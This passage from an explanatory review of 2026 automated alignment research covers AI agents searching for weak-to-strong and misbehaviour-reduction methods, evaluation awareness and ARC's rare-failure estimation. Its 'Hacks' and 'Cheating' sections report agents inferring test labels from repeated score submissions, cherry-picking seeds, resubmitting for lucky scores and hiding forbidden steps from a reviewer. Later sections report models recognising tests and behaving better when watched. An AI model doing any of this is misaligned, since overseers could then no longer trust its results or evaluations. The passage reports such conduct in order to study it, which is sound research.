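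Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without research directions. The agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To measure variety, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and computed the entropy of the mix. Entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, when nine agents work in nine different families, and 0 when they all work in the same one. Variety collapsed quickly in the undirected team but not in the team given directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the undirected team still reached almost three times the human PGR, or a little under 0.7. A few words of direction per agent therefore seem to have raised PGR by nearly 0.3, although some of that difference could be luck because each condition had only one team.

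### The methods the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, without identifying the one that reached 0.97.

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | Finds a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates better from worse answers without using labels, then adjusts the student towards confident predictions that don't depend on the order of the two answers | 0.93 |
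| EM posterior | Estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Trains only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student represents them | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the labels the teacher is surest of, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Makes the labels less definite on examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

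The EM posterior method treats each teacher label as unreliable evidence of the true label. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting a model to those estimates.

Before any training, the method measures the strong model's own preference within each pair of chat answers. It prompts the model to judge which answer is better, for instance using three wordings and both answer orders, giving six readings per pair. The average of these readings is the model's preference, and their spread shows how stable that preference is.

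The method next estimates how reliable the teacher is on each pair, without using any correct labels. It assumes that the teacher's error rate depends on four things it can observe: the teacher's confidence, the strong model's prediction, the stability of that prediction, and whether the two models agree. It then looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable, assuming the strong model's predictions are a reasonable guide to the truth.

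The method combines the two sources with Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better than answer B, and the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on pairs like this one, the probability that A is better falls to (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21%, and the method chooses B. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the probability is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, and the method chooses A.

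The student trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. The trained student is a better guide than the untrained model was, so the method uses its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, recomputes the probabilities and trains again. It runs this cycle twice.

Much of the student's performance here comes from what the strong model already knows. The top method in the table uses the teacher even less, mainly to weight the training examples and to decide which end of the pattern it has found means "better". Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed this, and it is a sensible way to raise PGR, but it depends on the strong model being right where the teacher is wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where that fails because the strong model is confidently wrong on exactly the examples the weak one can't judge. PGR is an average,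 so it can be high even if a student has a few such blind spots.

Wen and colleagues had worried that the agents would raise the score by piling up tricks, which would make the methods hard to reproduce elsewhere. The methods' complexity grew with PGR at first, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. They found some of the ideas, such as overlap density, alien, but understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have.

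### Other datasets and a production model

The researchers tested two of the methods from the chat dataset on mathematics and coding, which the agents had not used in this search. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

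Performance often drops between datasets even when the task is nominally the same. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested weak-to-strong training across collections of human preferences. In one setting, a weak teacher scored about 74 on HelpSteer3, one of the sources of the Anthropic chat data, but about 53 on another collection of preferences for helpful answers. Given such drops, a result of 0.94 on an entirely different task is good evidence that the agents found a real improvement.

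A trial on a commercial model was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of chat preferences. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to how they collected the strong model's preferences. They had made the model answer with a single letter, A or B, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that letting the model reason before choosing might help, but did not try it.

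The EM posterior method used in this trial had a PGR of 0.78, well below the best, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's results "vanished in production". The trial is therefore one failure of a middling method, and a plausible explanation for it remains untested. It does not show that the best method fails at scale, but there is also no evidence yet that any of the agents' methods improves a production model. No outside group seems to have published a replication by early December 2026, although Anthropic released the code and datasets.

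### Hacks that nobody predicted

The researchers had taken considerable care to make the datasets hard to exploit. In the coding data, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from difficulty alone. The agents found other exploits, none of which the researchers had predicted.

Some of the agents' methods exploited shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so a student could do well by picking it and ignoring the teacher. In coding, some agents worked out which programs had come from the same language model and which of those models tended to write correct code. Others wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which gives the correct labels without a teacher or student. These methods raised PGR but were useless for learning from a weak supervisor.

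The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, which resisted such shortcuts better. A test from a different source would not have been enough to expose the shortcuts. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the out-of-distribution test, presumably because it contained the same patterns.

Other hacks exploited the scoring server and would work on almost any dataset. On a test of 1,000 questions, with the teacher at 60% and the ceiling at 80% as before, each correct answer adds 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.005 of PGR. If an agent's predictions score 0.500 and it resubmits them with only one answer changed, from A to B, a new score of 0.505 means that B is correct, and 0.495 means that A is. The agents did this for the five questions on which they were least certain. Five labels can add at most 0.025 in this example,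 but an agent with unlimited submissions can go on to the next five.

Limiting submissions helps less than one might expect, because one score can carry information about many labels. If an agent changes two answers at once, the score rises by 0.010 when both new answers are right and falls by 0.010 when both are wrong, so a single submission often settles two labels. A test of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so each score carries at most about 10 bits of information, while the labels contain up to 1,000 bits. Ten submissions can therefore reveal at most a tenth of the information in the labels, but a few hundred could in principle reveal all of it. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the hacks only when it was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks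 appeared.

Scores also leak information when an agent isn't trying to work out individual labels. Training has random elements, such as the order in which a model sees the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Suppose that among equally good students, changing the seed makes accuracy vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, or 0.05 of PGR. The best of 100 seeds will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, an apparent PGR gain of 0.125 that would disappear on new questions. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the student with the best score, used it to train the next generation of students, and repeated the process.

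Burns and colleagues had measured how much access to the correct labels can improve a student's results. A student trained on a weak teacher's labels often improves at first, then gets worse as it picks up the teacher's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy on the correct labels peaked, and changing nothing else, added about 0.15 to PGR on the language benchmarks and 0.05 on reward modelling, compared with training to the end. They pointed out that this isn't a valid method, since a real supervisor would have no correct labels. They had also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, so they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of the process until the end.

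Wen and colleagues call their chat test held-out, but concede that with unlimited submissions it was essentially a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Anthropic detected and disqualified the hacks, but choosing methods by their test scores can still inflate the best result, and nobody has estimated how much of the 0.97 is due to this. The mathematics and coding results are better evidence of the best method's value because the chat search had no access to those labels. In the follow-up study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents optimise several benchmarks at once and kept another out of the search.

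### Training logs and evolutionary search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve choose which candidates to build on mainly by their scores. Wen and colleagues considered this kind of evolutionary search during development but preferred to let agents decide what to try next. They write that evolutionary search is good at maintaining variety but uses only an experiment's result. For example, a promising idea might get a negative PGR because the model's parameter updates became so large that training broke down. A search based on the score may then drop the whole line of work, while an agent can see the problem in the training log, lower the learning rate and rerun the experiment.

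Wen and colleagues also found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing. Without that sequence, the agents tended to test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment before running a full one. Having Claude write many specific ideas in advance also worked badly, because many of them sounded principled but were useless. The researchers made these observations in development runs and did not validate them at full scale.

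The preference makes sense given how long each score took. If every agent ran one two-hour experiment at a time, 800 agent-hours would allow only about 400 experiments, far fewer than the candidates FunSearch or AlphaEvolve goes through. The log of a two-hour training run may therefore be more useful than its score, whereas a search that scores each candidate in a second can discard everything about a failed candidate except the score.

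Other work from 2026 also gives agents more control, and some of it keeps the evolutionary search. *AgentDiscover* (2026) keeps AlphaEvolve's automatic scoring but has an agent run the search instead of a loop designed in advance by humans. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) keeps the evolutionary loop and has an agent write and debug each candidate before it is scored. This produces better candidates, but each one costs several times as much. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) combines long-running agents with populations like those of FunSearch. It also cites an experiment in which two simple diagnostic tools brought an agent's solutions one to two percentage points closer to the optimum.

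Inheritance, the central idea of evolutionary search, still seems to help when agents produce the candidates. In *AgentGA* (2026), every new agent starts in a fresh workspace, and some receive an archive of an earlier agent's work. Across 759 contests between new solutions and the ones they were meant to improve on, agents with an archive won 70.7% and agents that started from nothing won 17.8%. The shared forum and code store gave Anthropic's agents a similar advantage. The evidence favours giving the search more information than a score, but it doesn't show that evolutionary search is a mistake.

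### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Their experience supports this for problems like theirs. The agents produced ideas easily, while the humans had to choose the models, remove shortcuts from the data, patch the environment, catch the hacks and decide which tests to trust. Clark describes setting research directions as the only meaningful role a human played, which leaves out most of this work. The undirected team also did reasonably well.

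Agents can already do part of the work of building evaluations. *RSI-Forge* (2026) turns published papers into scored research tasks. One agent writes the task, the evaluator and a held-out test, and another reviews them. The agents must also reproduce the paper's method and show that it beats the starting solution on the held-out test, to confirm that improvement is possible. *Scientist World* (2026) builds similar environments without human involvement. But *RSI-Forge* starts from papers whose problems can already be evaluated automatically, so it reduces the work of building an evaluator without solving the problem of deciding what to measure.

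Ideas are probably also still a bottleneck on problems that lack automatic scoring. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but their papers received overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on, and both left more than half their budget unspent. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

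Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Still, the agents used a newer Claude model than the one that had reached a PGR of 0.97 on the scored problem. When a PGR is available, an agent finds out within hours that an approach has failed, but on the open-ended questions the agents had to judge this for themselves and did so poorly.

### From a scored problem to unscored ones

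Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong supervision method that works across many domains could train agents to judge fuzzy work, such as whether a research project is well scoped. Human judgements of such projects would serve as the weak labels, and the method would bring out whatever better judgement the model already has. Agents trained this way could evaluate research for which nobody can write a scoring program.

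For this to work, the method has to succeed where nobody can compute a PGR. Researchers would have to infer that it works from its record on tasks with known answers, and that record is mixed, since one method that did well on chat and mathematics harmed performance on coding. Bowkis and colleagues write that validating such a training method generally requires either predicting how it generalises or evaluating performance on the hard task itself.

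Burns and colleagues had also warned that their set-up may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably understand in detail how humans judge things, so they may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more readily than today's students imitate a small model's. Today's models have also read a great deal of human text about the tasks in these experiments, including good answers. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in the text in that way and might be harder to draw out. Both differences would make a high PGR on chat preferences too optimistic a guide to the real problem.

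Leike, who worked on both the OpenAI and the Anthropic study, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that for much of 2025 his team focused its research on overseeing more capable models on hard fuzzy tasks, but made little progress. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning, which would leave its techniques with little to improve.

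## A controlled experiment on benchmarks of misbehaviour

Researchers used language models to search for alignment methods before agents could run whole experiments. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) looked for a better loss function (the formula that training minimises) for teaching a model which of two answers people prefer. GPT-4 wrote each candidate as code, given the scores of earlier ones. The researchers trained a model with each candidate, and GPT-4 graded that model's answers on the benchmark MT-Bench. After about 100 candidates, the top score was 7.978 out of 10, against 7.888 for DPO, the standard method. But on a held-out test, the model trained with the top candidate beat GPT-4 in 10.7% of comparisons, against 11.2% for DPO. The team instead recommended DiscoPOP, a candidate that scored 7.916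 on MT-Bench but reached 13.2% on the held-out test and did well on other tasks.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents much more freedom in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic released in August 2026. The agents had to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models, and they could change the training data as well as the loss. Their score came from public benchmarks of behaviour, such as sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse, rather than from correct labels as in the April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. Some of these benchmarks score answers with a fixed rule, and others use a language model.

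### How a run worked

Each run dealt with one failure in one model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then searched in parallel for methods that worked, for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent read the survey and the shared leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any of its results. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents tried between 151 and 221 methods in nine of the ten runs, and 44 in the run on reward hacking.

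The April agents had submitted predictions, which let them work out correct labels by changing a few answers at a time. Chen and colleagues accepted only trained models and returned only summary scores. Their agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw a test question. Before any training, a monitor read the agent's code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or data written by the agent or a larger model. Without the ban on model-written data, an agent could have trained the small model to imitate Claude.

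For each failure, the researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents, chosen to test the same mechanism in a different setting. For deception, the agents optimised three parts of MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its stated belief under pressure. The hidden test, DeceptionBench, gives the model other incentives to deceive. Neither benchmark covers a model that lies because it was instructed to, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate mechanism. Some hidden tests were closer to the optimised ones. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, used more text-adventure games from a collection that the agents were already optimising.

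### The geometric-mean score

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the gap. The formula resembles PGR, but uses a perfect score in place of the fully supervised model's score.

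Each run scored three to five benchmarks and combined their closed fractions into a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. The score is zero if even one benchmark is at or below its baseline, so a trick that works on only one benchmark scores zero. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0. If it closes 1% on the third, it still scores only about 20%, while a method that closes 50% on all three scores 50%.

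The weakest benchmark therefore has a large effect on the overall score. The winning method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%, which implies it closed only about 8% on the third.

### What the agents achieved

| Failure | Behaviour the benchmarks penalise | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
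| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model believes is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data the model is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in a disguised form | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | 57% |
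| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

On the hidden benchmark, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains on the hidden benchmark held for the larger models too.

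The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to make this choice, so they needed a new, independent test. They ran behavioural audits with Petri, in which an auditor model invents a scenario meant to provoke the misbehaviour and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

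Gemma 2 2B, the target model, correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, but may give a different answer if the user offers a tip for hearing what they want to hear. In the winning method for reducing deception, the agent trained the model to repeat under pressure the answer it had given to the plain question. A model trained only on such examples might learn to ignore everything that accompanies a question, including legitimate instructions. The agent therefore added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, and trained the model to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. It also added examples that taught the model to keep following harmless formatting instructions.

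Most of the agents' methods refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with restrictions. When agents could only use ordinary supervised training, they closed at most 6% of the gap, even with a free choice of data. Allowing one extra loss term that pulls the model's predictions towards those of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 19%. Each condition had only one run, but the results suggest that the agents needed freedom to change the training objective as well as the data.

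Higher benchmark scores did not always bring better audit scores. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard:

| Method | Prompt injection, audit score | Deception, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 10th percentile | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Near the middle | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Winner | 2.1 | 5.7 |

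Almost all of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Beyond that point, the benchmarks may stop being informative, the small models may be near their limit, or progress may simply be slower. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right. But an agent that sees only the benchmark score cannot detect when further gains stop mattering.

### Optimising a single benchmark

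The researchers tested whether several benchmarks were necessary by letting one team optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others from the usual set, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. But it also closed 69% on InjecAgent, the hidden test in the main experiment. Someone who checked the method only on InjecAgent would have concluded that it generalised well.

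A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimised different benchmarks, and every team made progress on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks that a team had not seen, its winner's average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can also score well on a single benchmark of harmful requests by refusing everything. In the jailbreak experiment, the researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A score based only on harmful requests would have ranked such models highest.

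### What the capability check missed

Every method in the main experiment had to pass a capability check on three benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a length limit. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any benchmark was entirely below the untrained model's.

This check can detect only large losses. If a model satisfies 75% of the 200 IFEval prompts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 12 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at 11 to 13 points, and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

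Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods. For five failures, including deception, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The agent that won on deception had added examples specifically to protect instruction-following, but they did not prevent the drop. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but if the methods had no real effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons are not fully independent, because several runs shared a target model, but a real loss is still by far the most likely explanation.

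The methods mostly preserved mathematical ability and general knowledge, although the reward hacking method lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. The researchers did not test other abilities, such as programming.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

The winning scores are also likely to be too high, because picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky ones, as it does with random seeds. If 150 methods are equally good and the errors in their scores are normally distributed, each score has a 99.53% chance of being less than 2.6 standard errors above the true value. The chance that all 150 are below that level is 0.9953^150, or about one half, so the highest score will typically be about 2.6 standard errors too high.

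The benchmarks had about 200 questions on average. Suppose, for example, that a run uses three such benchmarks and every method raises the score on each from 0.4 to 0.7, closing half the gap to a perfect score. The standard error of a score of 0.7 is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 0.032. That is 5.4% of the 0.6 gap, and averaging the three benchmarks reduces it to about 3.1%. The best of 150 methods would then appear to close about 58% of the gap instead of 50%.

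The real bias is probably smaller than this calculation suggests. The methods differ in quality, so fewer of them have a realistic chance of ranking first, and they are all tested on the same questions, so some of the chance variation in their scores is shared. The top-ranked methods' gains on the hidden benchmark don't have this bias, because nobody used that benchmark to rank them.

The bias matters most for the comparison with human researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each published on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The team trained the target model three times using each idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents overtook that idea after an average of 6.4 hours of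 searching.

Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates this with deception, where the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, and the human ideas closed 20%. But this compares the best of more than 150 attempts with the average of six proposals. The same summary reports that the best agent method did about 20% better than the best human proposal, which must have closed nearly 70%.

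The researchers also never saw a score, whereas the agents received one after every attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so one benchmark that fails to improve is enough to make it zero, and a researcher who saw the result could have tried to fix it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison. The agents also cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

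Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea reached about the same scores as thirty in which they did not. In the April experiment, short human directions had seemed to help a great deal, but there was only one team per condition.

### Ten failures at once, and a commercial model

Fixing one failure may make another worse, so in further experiments the agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, using larger models. Testing every candidate on 30 to 50 benchmarks would have been slow, so Chen and colleagues had the agents optimise directly for the Petri audit. Each submitted model went through 548 conversations, and a judge rated all ten behaviours.

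To score a method, the team multiplied the share of behaviours that improved by the geometric mean of those improvements. If five of the ten improve by 40%, the score is 0.5 × 40% = 20%, the same as if all ten improve by 20%. An ordinary geometric mean would have been too strict, since one behaviour that failed to improve would have reduced the score to zero. After a week, the best accepted methods scored 22% on the 32-billion-parameter GLM-4 and 39% on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

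The ten behaviours rarely conflicted with each other, but they did conflict with helpfulness. The highest-scoring submission on GLM-4 reached 48%, but the team rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections on that model. The accepted scores therefore depend heavily on where the researchers set the limit for refusals.

The same approach came close to the results of Anthropic's own training on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

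This result is better than that of the April trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was within the noise. But the search chose its winner by audit score, and Chen and colleagues give no held-out result for the winner. They also caution that the audit covers only ten failures, so a similar score does not mean the two models are equally well aligned overall.

### Cheating

After each run, a second monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the bias described above. In ten, an agent created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

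Only one of these attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a winning method. The 2.4% figure covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or fit its methods to the held-out data.

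### Failures that the method cannot reach

The approach requires a benchmark, and some failures have none. A failure may have appeared only in the newest models, or been too rare or minor in earlier ones for anyone to build a test. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have, and automatically turning a few examples of a new failure into a test, though someone would still have to notice the first examples.

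Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. The agents in the main experiment could try about 150 methods because training took half an hour and testing about the same. If each test took three days, five agents in parallel could complete only 50 tests in a month. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether their improvements last through further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally receive.

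### Does a better audit score mean a better-aligned model?

A test is useful only if models behave in it as they do in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of risky situations. One training method reduces this to 10% everywhere. Another reduces it to 10% in conversations that look like tests but leaves it at 40% elsewhere. Both models get the same audit score, so optimising that score does not favour the first method.

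Models can often tell tests from real use. When assessing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic asked it to rate how likely various transcripts were to be tests. The model easily distinguished fully simulated audits from real work sessions, even though Anthropic had put far more effort into making the audits realistic than most tests receive. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real sessions from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for its predecessor. Realism is especially difficult for Petri because it simulates all its users and tools.

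Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had shown almost no signs of recognising tests but nearly matched American models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models represent tests and real use differently in their internal activity. One of the six, Olmo 3 7B, belongs to the same family as the target model in two of Chen and colleagues' ten runs.

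In the experiments on ten failures at once, Chen and colleagues rejected any model that showed more awareness of being tested than the untrained one. But their judge saw only what the model wrote. Both untrained open models scored almost exactly 1, the lowest possible value, yet they could still have recognised the tests without saying so. Anthropic's examination of Opus 4.8's internal activity suggests that such unstated awareness exists. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was considering a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output had mentioned.

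Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Anthropic audited Opus 4.8 while suppressing patterns of internal activity associated with being tested, the model misbehaved moderately more often, for instance by deceiving users or leaving out important facts. Suppressing unrelated patterns had a similar but mostly smaller effect, and all the interventions made the model's answers generally worse. Damage to the model may therefore explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

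A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports doing this in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. It reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it compares the models in only one environment. If the difference is real, though, results from one model may be a poor guide to how its successor responds to a test.

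Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. A model's guess about what the test was measuring mattered most. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

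*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports, however, that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

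The direction of the error in Chen and colleagues' audit scores is therefore unknown. The error is probably a bigger problem for the Opus 4.8 result than for the small models, since more capable models are generally better at recognising tests. Several benchmarks, a hidden benchmark and the audits agree, which is good evidence that the agents' methods change behaviour across a range of tests. But a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test could pass them all.

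More realistic audits may narrow the gap. Anthropic now runs some audits with real software on isolated computers, starting from records of its employees' sessions. Opus 4.8 was much less able to distinguish these from real use. But most of the text in these audits comes from the original session, with only a few invented turns at the end, which may be why they look real. The method also works only for situations similar to those employees have already encountered.

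## An open competition on predicting a network's output from its weights

An audit shows how a model behaves only in the situations it tests. If a model would sabotage its user in one conversation out of a billion, an audit of several hundred conversations will almost certainly miss it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, hopes to calculate the frequency of such failures from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

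ARC used to have no clear way to tell whether this research was making progress. It had earlier worked on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report things it knows but leaves out of its answers. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor writes that the problem made philosophical sense to them, but that they had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. In 2025 ARC set a measurable goal, and in 2026 it offered prizes for progress on a simple version of that goal.

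### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a plan for training a safer model. Developers build a catastrophe detector, a program that reads an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They then look for kinds of input that make catastrophes likely, and train the model to cause fewer catastrophes. The search and the training both need the detector's average result over many inputs, which is the probability of a catastrophe. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, but ARC treats that as a separate problem and concentrates on estimating the average, which is hard when catastrophes are rare.

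Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who could only run the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ of them to expect a single catastrophe, which would take more than 30 years at a billion inputs a second. If they knew about the three conditions, they could estimate the probability of each from about a million inputs, three million in all, and multiply the results.

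This shortcut depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If the first two always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the shortcut's estimate, and the three separate estimates would not reveal the mistake. Knowledge of independence has to come from the structure of the model.

### The matching sampling principle

Estimating a network's average output from N random inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC's conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network, an algorithm can use the weights and a short explanation of the network's structure to achieve an average squared error of at most V/N in about the same time. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of what it means to understand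 a network's mechanisms.

The explanation is meant for the algorithm to use. ARC expects it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Most research on how networks work instead aims for a partial explanation that a person can follow.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose simple reasoning about the weights predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm counts those hundred inputs as 1 and keeps the prediction of 0 for all the others, unless the explanation includes a structural reason to change it. This approach makes more sense for a model than for a coin, because a model might behave well only where people test it.

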